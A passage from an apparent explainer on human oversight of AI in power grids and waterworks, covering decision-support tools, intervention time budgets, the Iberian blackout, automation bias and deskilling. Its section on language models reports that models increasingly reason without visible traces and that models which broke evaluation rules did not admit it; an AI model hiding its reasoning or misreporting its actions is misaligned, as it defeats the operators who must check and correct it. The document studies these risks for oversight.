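3. It links these layouts into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that reflects how heavily the lines are loaded and how much switching the operators must do. The software changes the importance of each factor many times and finds the cheapest plans each time.
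4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
5. It checks these with the more exact simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations.

GridOptions searches with explicit criteria and uses no trained neural network, so it is easier to explain than ACAT. Its success with operators therefore doesn't show that they would understand a learned controller.

A table on the screen shows each plan's heaviest line loading for every period and the number of substations to switch. The operator can open a plan to see individual lines and switches. In one example, the usual layout would leave lines overloaded for many hours if a piece of equipment failed. An alternative plan removed the overload in all but one period by switching two substations in the morning. Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

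The operator therefore has to weigh a lighter load on the lines against extra switching, and can use information that the software lacked, such as a crew's plans for the next day. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that seeing evidence for and against several options protects operators both from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, and from ignoring good advice. This is plausible, but comparing plans also takes effort. TenneT found that a new set of plans every day could overload operators, who must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar plan before using it. The calculations also took too long. In the first deployment, operators therefore saw a fixed shortlist, which the software tested against each new day's forecast. TenneT planned to revise the list perhaps once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. It accepted that the list might miss the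 best plan for a given day so that operators could use plans they already knew.

All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part in a later study, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task and four operators needed no help, for an average score of 90 out of 100. Trust was moderate, at 69. Three operators also rated their workload, and all put it near the minimum, but the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first round.

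This is better evidence than a test with one person and a prototype, but it mainly shows that operators can navigate the tool. Viebahn and colleagues note that they included no case where the AI gave a poor suggestion, so the study cannot show whether operators would recognise a bad plan, especially under pressure.

What operators need from the tool depends on how much time they have. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT operators think aloud during two control-room sessions. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans, but the weather forecast may be wrong. In real time, they know where the congestion is but have only minutes to deal with it. Information in GridOptions flows only from the software to the operator. Koster and colleagues propose letting operators lock the layout of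 one substation and ask for a new calculation, or test a plan made for one forecast against another forecast. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would also let operators enter their own plans for comparison, and want the tool to display its uncertainty. Such changes could help operators learn when the advice is unreliable, but nobody has yet tested them in live operation.

A report published by NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, found that existing software for rearranging grids has minimal user interfaces, which makes it less effective in control rooms.

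### When other companies use AI

A grid operator may also have to respond to AI that other companies run. An article from RAND, an American research organisation, describes simulations in which the grid's performance slipped as more operators gained AI. According to the article, those without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the underlying working paper gives a different cause for the decline.

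Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing mathematical game. Some players generate electricity, and others buy it for groups of consumers. In each round, the game picks one player, who may change how much it produces or consumes. The probability that this player chooses option *a* is

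P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(b))

Here u(a) is the player's payoff from option *a*, and the sum covers every option *b* that the player can consider. T sets how strongly the player favours the best option. Players usually choose well but sometimes choose badly. Players with AI could consider every possible level of production or consumption, while those without it could consider only levels close to their current one.

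The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each case. With few AI players, the total benefit to everyone climbed towards its maximum, which is near zero on the model's scale. As the number of AI players grew, in more of the runs the total benefit fell to about minus 4.5 million and stayed there. The researchers separately tested three other advantages of AI (more frequent decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option), and none had this effect.

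Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to the size of the moves. A player with AI could occasionally make a bad choice far from its current level, and the players who moved next could not make up the difference. Players without AI also made bad choices, but these were small enough for others to offset. The same fall occurred when the researchers reran the original game, in which every player had the full range of options.

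The model gave the simulated players without AI the payoffs of their nearby options, so they had no understanding that the AI could have disrupted. The result therefore supports limiting how far an AI can change output in one step more than it supports explaining the AI's moves. It also comes from a single model that did not include overloaded lines or spreading failures. A neighbour's AI might well confuse real operators, but these simulations are not evidence that it would.

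### Language models and their written reasoning

Language models seem easier to understand, because an operator can ask one for its reasons in plain English. Many also write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a second AI can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure among the places where organisations may use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

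Monitorability is getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on had weakened in pre-release tests of models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

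Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The tests did not cover control-room tasks, but a model with this ability might work out a series of switching actions and leave little trace of how it did so.

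Operators cannot depend on a model to report accurately afterwards what it did. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models that broke the rules of a task in AISI's cybersecurity tests did not reliably admit it when asked. Operators should therefore check a model's account of its actions against the plant's own data.

GridMind, an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses language models to interpret requests and coordinate the work, and takes all its numerical results from established simulation tools. An engineer can therefore inspect a simulation's inputs and outputs without relying on the model's explanation. But if the language model chooses which storm to simulate or which power lines to include, the calculation can be correct and still not address the engineer's question.

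## Is there time for a person to step in?

An operator who knows exactly what an AI is doing wrong can still be too late to stop it. An override works only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + equipment delay < time to serious harm

Timing starts when the fault begins, which may be long before an alarm sounds. The equipment delay is the time the plant takes to respond after the operator acts, such as the minutes a large valve takes to close. If switching off the AI leaves the plant under manual control, the time operators need to establish safe manual control also counts.

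Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, divide an operator's response to an alarm into much the same stages. They add that an alarm must stay noticeable as others arrive, or the operator may see it and then lose track of it.

### A sudden power shortfall

European grids run at 50 Hz, a frequency set by the speed of their spinning generators. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. It initially falls at a rate of

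f0 × ΔP / 2H

f0 is the normal frequency, and ΔP is the shortfall as a share of the generators' total capacity. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the generators' rotation could supply their full output. The 2 is there because this energy depends on the square of the speed, so a generator that loses 1 percent of its energy slows by about half a percent.

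Suppose an AI that manages a large fleet of batteries wrongly stops them from discharging and leaves the grid 5 percent short. If H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.05 / 8, or 0.31 Hz per second. With no automatic response, it would take 3.2 seconds to fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz, where grids in continental Europe start cutting off customers automatically. If H were 2 seconds, the same fall would take 1.6 seconds.

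On a real grid, other generators and batteries automatically raise their output within seconds, which slows the fall. But an operator could barely read the alarm in 3.2 seconds, let alone work out that the batteries were responsible.

### Too much chlorine

Water tanks give people far longer. Suppose a tank holds four hours' worth of flow and contains 1 mg/L of chlorine, and an AI mistakenly raises the incoming water to 10 mg/L. If the water mixes thoroughly and little chlorine decays, the concentration after t hours is

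C(t) = 10 − 9e^(−t/4)

The difference in chlorine concentration between the tank and the incoming water starts at 9 mg/L and shrinks by the same proportion every hour. The tank reaches 4 mg/L when the difference has fallen to 6 mg/L, which happens when e^(−t/4) = 6/9, so t = 4 × ln(1.5) = 1.62 hours, or about 97 minutes. That is a cautious deadline for the operator, because the US limit of 4 mg/L for chlorine in drinking water is an average over a year, and an hour above it would not poison anyone.

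Whether 97 minutes is enough depends largely on the alarm setting. An alarm set at 2 mg/L sounds after 28 minutes, leaving 69, while one set at 3 mg/L sounds after 60 minutes, leaving 37. If the operator needs an hour to find the cause, drive to the site and stop the dosing pump, only the 2 mg/L alarm sounds early enough. Even that alarm is too late if the pipe between the pump and the tank still holds ten minutes' worth of over-chlorinated water.

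A tank that holds only 15 minutes of flow would reach 4 mg/L of chlorine in six minutes. If a failed chlorine sensor caused the overdose, the operator might learn of it only from a manual sample or a customer's complaint.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and parts of France, according to Bialek (2026). A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The automation involved was conventional, mainly protection relays that disconnect equipment at fixed thresholds, power plants that followed fixed rules, and automatic load shedding.

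The problem was high voltage. As UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* explains, voltage tends to be highest when transmission lines carry little power, as on a sunny day when local solar panels meet much of the demand. Grid operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Generators can absorb some of it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed.

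The timeline below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage in Spain starts to vary significantly |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid oscillates |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation swings large areas of the European grid against each other |
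| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to neighbouring countries are open |
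| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first of these disconnections and 84 seconds from the start of the voltage rise. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Each plant that cut its output or disconnected therefore absorbed less, which pushed the voltage higher and made more plants disconnect. Load shedding, which cuts off customers, worked as designed, but it was built mainly to counter falling frequency. It also takes load off the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

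Operators had shunt reactors that could have helped, but at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, partly because low voltage during the oscillations had required operators to disconnect some of them. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E found that they could not reconnect the rest in time. The panel recommends automatic switching.

The danger was also hard to see coming. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, puts the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer at 417.9 kV when it disconnected. Spain's upper limit was 435 kV, so the reading looked normal. pv magazine reports that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. According to the research institute EPRI, the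 software that helps operators judge a grid's security typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event triggers it, so even runs five minutes apart could miss the whole collapse.

People had more influence before 12:32. Operators in Spain and France had minutes to respond to the oscillations, and they damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports from Spain. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. A generating unit in Andalusia had already become unavailable on the evening of 27 April. The Spanish grid operator replaced it overnight but decided in the morning, after a security assessment, that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other recorded day in 2025. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could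 have prevented the cascade, so decisions made hours ahead mattered more than anything an operator could do in the last minute.

The blackout was a different kind of emergency from the one in the frequency calculation above. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says inertia before the blackout was above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends. Its account could be self-serving, but the panel also found in simulations that more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

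People had hours to restore the power, and they needed that time. Several Spanish regions failed to restart from their own power plants and had to draw power from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine reports that Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's transmission system at about 4:00 a.m.

### How much time standards allow

Nuclear regulators assume that people need much longer than a minute. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says automatic systems should keep a plant safe for about 30 minutes without any human action. ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication of the problem. The association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused the problem, which gives the operator less time if the indication is late.

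ONR's 30-minute figure is a design rule meant to make engineers build large enough automatic systems, not a measurement of how quickly operators respond. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they face many alarms and don't yet know what has happened. During this half hour, operators may start a safety system early, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

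Some people can safely respond sooner. ONR's example is a crane driver who is already controlling the load, gets a clear alarm, and always responds by stopping the crane. Switching off an AI could be almost as simple if one button always starts a reliable automatic fallback. But finding out which of six pumps the AI is running badly is much more like diagnosing a reactor fault.

Work outside the control room takes longer. International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, which ONR quotes, suggests minimum times of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the site. When the control room directs the work, ONR wants at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the task. A water utility would therefore need more than an hour after the alarm to respond if its operator had a 40-minute drive to the dosing pump. This would be too long for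 the chlorine tank, even with the alarm set at 2 mg/L.

Plant owners can also underestimate how much time their staff need. *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a revised emergency procedure at the Salem Unit 2 reactor. After a small leak, operators would have had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling system to a different water supply. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this if a valve failed to close automatically. The simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew tests left out the extra work it would cause. The NRC also said that operator action cannot replace automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits.

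An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, estimates reasonable response times for nuclear operators. In 1995, an NRC advisory committee opposed using the 1994 edition to settle the question because its technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time particular actions require.

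Other industries that handle dangerous materials generally work out how much time an operator has to respond to each alarm. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines *Operator Response Time* as the time from the alarm until action is required to prevent the consequences. Despite its name, this is the time available to the operator, so a company has to measure or estimate separately how long the operator takes to respond.

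HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm, but gives no standard number of minutes for that response. For the lower class of safety alarm, the company can claim to reduce risk by a factor of up to 10. This assumes that the sensor, alarm and human response together fail at least one in ten times they are needed. To claim more, the company has to treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system.

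Even an operator given plenty of time to respond can run out of it when many alarms arrive together. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, describes an alarm flood as a rate of alarms too high for an operator to manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each. Hunter and colleagues warn that alarm-counting software rarely shows whether an operator can find the cause and respond. Their own tool checks each critical alarm against 35 statements about its design, but they had tested only a prototype.

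These allowances come from conventional plants. An operator supervising an AI may also have to work out whether the AI caused the problem or is correctly responding to one, which would make the diagnosis take longer.

### What people can do at each speed

People can take three roles in controlling a process: they can set limits beforehand, approve actions, or intervene while the AI is running.

| Time before harm | Example | Suitable human role |
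|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit, which a relay detects and a breaker cuts off | Set limits beforehand |
| Seconds | Grid frequency after a sudden loss of supply | Set limits beforehand |
| About a minute | The voltage rise in Spain | Set limits beforehand, then restore service |
| About 15 minutes | Low voltage at a substation after a line fails | Intervene, using a practised procedure |
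| An hour or more | Chlorine rising in a large tank | Intervene, if the alarm is early enough |
| A day | A plan for relieving congested power lines | Approve each plan |
| Years | Polluted groundwater spreading through soil | Approve changes and review results |

A single AI may need more than one kind of human oversight. If an AI manages a fleet of batteries, a person could approve the next day's charging schedule, set the largest change the AI may make in one second, and intervene if the batteries are emptying too early in the evening. Requiring approval is suitable only where waiting is safe. If an AI recommends load shedding two minutes before a line fails, an operator who spends three minutes checking the advice will be too late to prevent the failure.

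CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI controls, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety standard. People can spend weeks choosing a threshold, and a computer can then apply it in a fraction of a second. Separate automatic safety layers can also act without waiting for a person.

Limits can also give people more time. If the dosing controller is blocked from raising chlorine in the incoming water above 5 mg/L, the tank in the earlier example takes more than five and a half hours to reach 4 mg/L, instead of 97 minutes. With a cap of 4 mg/L, the tank never goes above 4, even if nobody notices the mistake for a week. However, that cap would also stop the AI from adding extra chlorine during a contamination emergency, so an operator would need a way to raise it. People can also set limits badly. In Spain, some power plants disconnected at voltages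 they should have withstood because their protection thresholds were too low.

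## Do people override the AI when they should?

People who supervise an AI can let a bad action through or stop a good one, and in experiments they often make both mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from conventional automation or from tasks such as judging prices and reading medical images, so it applies to AI in control rooms only indirectly.

### Counting both mistakes

Suppose an AI changes the pressure setpoint at a pumping station every 15 minutes. It makes 100,000 changes in just under three years, and 0.1 percent of them, or 100, are wrong. The operator catches 80 percent of the wrong changes and needlessly stops 2 percent of the right ones. These rates are invented, but they describe someone who is fairly good at the job.

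Of the 100 wrong changes, the operator stops 80 and misses 20. The operator also stops 2 percent of the 99,900 good changes, or 1,998. Only about one override in 26 is therefore justified.

Let M be the cost of a wrong change that goes through and N the cost of a needless override. The operator's overrides save 80 × M and cost 1,998 × N, so they pay only if M is more than about 25 times N. More generally, if p is the share of changes that are wrong, h the share of wrong changes the operator catches and f the share of right changes the operator stops, overriding pays when

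M / N > f(1 − p) / (h × p)

The required ratio rises as the AI improves, if the operator stays the same.

| Share of changes that are wrong | Average time between wrong changes | Wrong changes caught | Needless overrides | M must exceed N by a factor of |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 25 hours | 800 | 1,980 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 80 | 1,998 | 25 |
| 0.01% | 3.5 months | 8 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 0.001% | Almost 3 years | 0.8 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

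Oversight can still be worthwhile at the bottom of the table. If a needless override wastes $10 of electricity and a missed error bursts a water main, costing $100,000, the ratio is 10,000. But M is an average, and most wrong setpoints probably do little harm. The calculation also leaves out the cost of keeping people ready to intervene and assumes that a needless override is never dangerous.

The operator can also become more or less suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, distinguishes between how well people can tell good from bad and how much evidence they want before they act. Suppose the operator demands stronger evidence and now catches only 50 percent of the wrong changes but stops only 0.2 percent of the right ones. That gives 50 justified overrides and about 200 needless ones, so M has to be only 4 times N,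 but the operator misses 30 more errors. Becoming more suspicious again would catch those 30 but add about 1,800 needless overrides, which makes sense only if an error does more than 60 times as much harm as a needless override. Better instruments could help the operator both catch more errors and make fewer needless overrides.

Real people can do much worse than this imaginary operator. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode about 39 percent of its wrong advice and 28 percent of its right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had always followed the AI.

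### Too much trust and too little

Complacency means failing to check a machine closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and beginners are susceptible, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

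Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output unchecked, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem, such as a falling reservoir, because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows the machine's bad advice, for example by accepting a lower pressure setpoint when a gauge across town already shows pressure is too low.

Complacency can be a reasonable use of limited attention. An operator with forty alarms to deal with and an AI that has made no mistakes for months has good reason to look at the alarms instead of checking the AI. The effort of correcting the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its errors when this took extra work or when they had a favourable view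 of AI. Operators would probably also correct fewer errors in a control room where they can accept advice with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

Several recent experiments, however, found more distrust than trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias in only about 7 percent of cases among pathologists, who were reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs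 than when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake.

These results don't establish that trained operators will be sceptical enough. The cadets and pathologists had formed their own view before they saw the AI's, so they had something to defend. An operator who watches a closed-loop AI may have no view of what the pressure should be at 3:15 in the morning. The military experiment also measured only errors of commission, while the main danger for someone watching a screen that shows no alarms is an error of omission.

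Independent judgement can reduce needless overrides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 percent of the time, while people who received the AI's advice in the usual way accepted it only 34 percent of the time. The method's advantage came from accepting more of the AI's correct decisions, not from catching more of its errors. A grid company could use it for decisions that leave time to ask a colleague, such as the next day's switching plan.

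Giving people more information about an AI does not necessarily help them catch its errors. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants the AI's separate assessments of the car's photographs and its technical specifications. When the two assessments agreed, participants took this as confirmation, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5 to 25 percent. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. Participants did not change their behaviour when the assessments conflicted. Written explanations led them to accept more of the right advice but had no measurable effect on how many errors they caught.

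Both assessments came from the same AI model, so they could share its mistakes. Similarly, two AI displays in a waterworks that depend on the same drifting sensor would match even though both were wrong.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Human-factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that the more of a task a machine does, the better the work goes in normal conditions and the worse people cope when the machine fails. The name comes from the way taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

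In the meta-analysis, more automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34) and worse situation awareness (−0.29). The meta-analysis calculated these correlations by ranking the degrees of automation within each experiment and comparing the ranking with the results. The scale runs from −1, when more automation always went with worse results, to +1, when it always went with better ones.

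The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only a few of them measured it. This is probably because people who choose actions themselves keep track of the system. If so, an AI that forecasts battery charge is less likely to leave operators unprepared than one that tells them which generator to start. But most of the experiments used students, and the method counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so the results give little indication of the size of the effect.

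Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation reduces operators' situation awareness and worsens their performance during failures. They studied licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator, a far more realistic setting than a student laboratory. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, and their performance during failures did not get worse.

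Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because the software that guided crews through their procedures never failed. The failure was in a valve in the simulated plant, and working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Their first objection is the strongest, because it means the nuclear study cannot show how well crews would cope with wrong advice. They accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in complex real work. Operators who rarely do a task may also lose the skill for it, which would make any takeover harder.

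### When the AI is better than the person

A person with an AI usually does better than the person alone, but often worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different tasks, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

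The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In more than 95 percent of cases, the person made the final decision. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
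| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This means that operators need to be able to do the job themselves to override the AI well.

These experiments tested AI that is now outdated, and results were already changing within the review. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 found no overall gain or loss. Newer evidence shows a loss again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the review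 cannot show that this division caused the improvement.

For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the review's 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Another experiment is consistent with its findings, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions it had low confidence about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

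As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where letting people make the final decision lowers the average score. But an average score is a poor measure for a waterworks, because slightly high pressure and a burst main each count as one error. People also get plenty of practice spotting mistakes when an AI is wrong a quarter of the time. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether an operator would catch one dangerous action in 10,000.

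### Three Mile Island

An operator can cause a disaster by overriding a machine. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

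During the accident at Three Mile Island, an automatic safety system correctly started pumping in emergency water. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. They had learned never to let the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, fill up completely. According to the NRC, no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core, and the staff took a high water level in the pressurizer as a sign that it did. In fact, much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with a valve stuck open.

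The operators at Three Mile Island could intervene and wanted to protect the plant, but they misunderstood what was happening, so a better override button would have made no difference. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) told plant owners to review their procedures and training to ensure that operators do not override automatic safety actions. Britain's nuclear inspectors apply a similar rule.

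*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of the climb, and a pilot's corrections would make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must stay out of the loop but watch the launch closely.

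The reactor's emergency pumps had one well-defined job, as does the flight computer during a launch. An AI trained to balance electricity costs against reservoir levels has a much less definite task, and its owners may have no comparable evidence that it is right when the operator disagrees, so neither example justifies deferring to it as much. A utility could reasonably make such an AI easy to switch off while making the safety system that protects the plant hard to disable.

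### Blame without control

Other investigations of Three Mile Island blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but denied that operator error was the fundamental cause. It also criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for concentrating on large pipe breaks.

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the accident as an example of a "moral crumple zone". She argued that when an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

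In a 2022 study, Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

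One reply to the claim that people cannot oversee AI is that oversight involves more than an operator watching a screen. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they happen from people who examine the AI's performance over days or weeks and have it retrained or redesigned. An engineer with three months of pump records may find a pattern of small errors that no operator could see during a shift. This reply is good and is compatible with Green's demand for evidence, but the slower review does not help when a dangerous action must be stopped immediately.

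Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. Kahn would address this by testing systems, training users and writing rules that hold commanders as well as operators responsible for accidents, as armed forces already do when ships run aground. A water utility with three technical employees has less control over its staff and training than armed forces do.

Human oversight may also work better in infrastructure than in the cases Green had in mind. When an algorithm advises a judge on whether to release a defendant, nobody may ever learn whether a different decision would have been better, whereas a pump operator finds out by morning whether the reservoir filled. This feedback should help operators learn when to distrust the AI, if their instruments show what is actually happening, as those at Three Mile Island did not.

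*Don't blame me* tested how responsible people feel when an AI narrows their choices. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, the AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available until the last emergency, when every action led to a crash.

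Participants with only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The group with one option, and so no real choice, also made the best decisions, while cutting the options from six to four or two brought no significant improvement. The participants were members of the public in a simulation with nothing at stake, so trained operators might feel differently. The result still led the researchers to ask whether the law should require a human overseer when an AI leaves only one option.

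## Does relying on AI erode the skill to run a system without it?

Relying on AI probably erodes the skill to run a system without it, because people forget skills they stop using. In a Polish study, doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths in the months after it was introduced than they had before. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for a power grid or a waterworks, so the case for deskilling in control rooms rests on other occupations and on an argument more than forty years old.

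Deskilling covers several kinds of loss. An experienced operator can forget how to balance the pumps by hand, though practice can bring the skill back. A new operator may never learn it. Knowledge of a particular site, such as how low the water in a certain tank can safely get, can be lost when an operator retires, and practice can't recover it if nobody wrote it down.

### Bainbridge's argument

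*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants under conventional automatic control. Designers who consider operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires a skill that operators don't practise while they watch it run. Bainbridge cites studies in which operators had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators moved it smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching, a once-skilled operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

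Suppose such an operator switches off the AI at the pumping station and speeds up the pump to raise the pressure from 3.5 to 4 bar, but the pressure climbs to 4.4. The operator cannot tell whether a valve has failed or the adjustment was too large. Each further correction takes attention away from the fault that made the takeover necessary.

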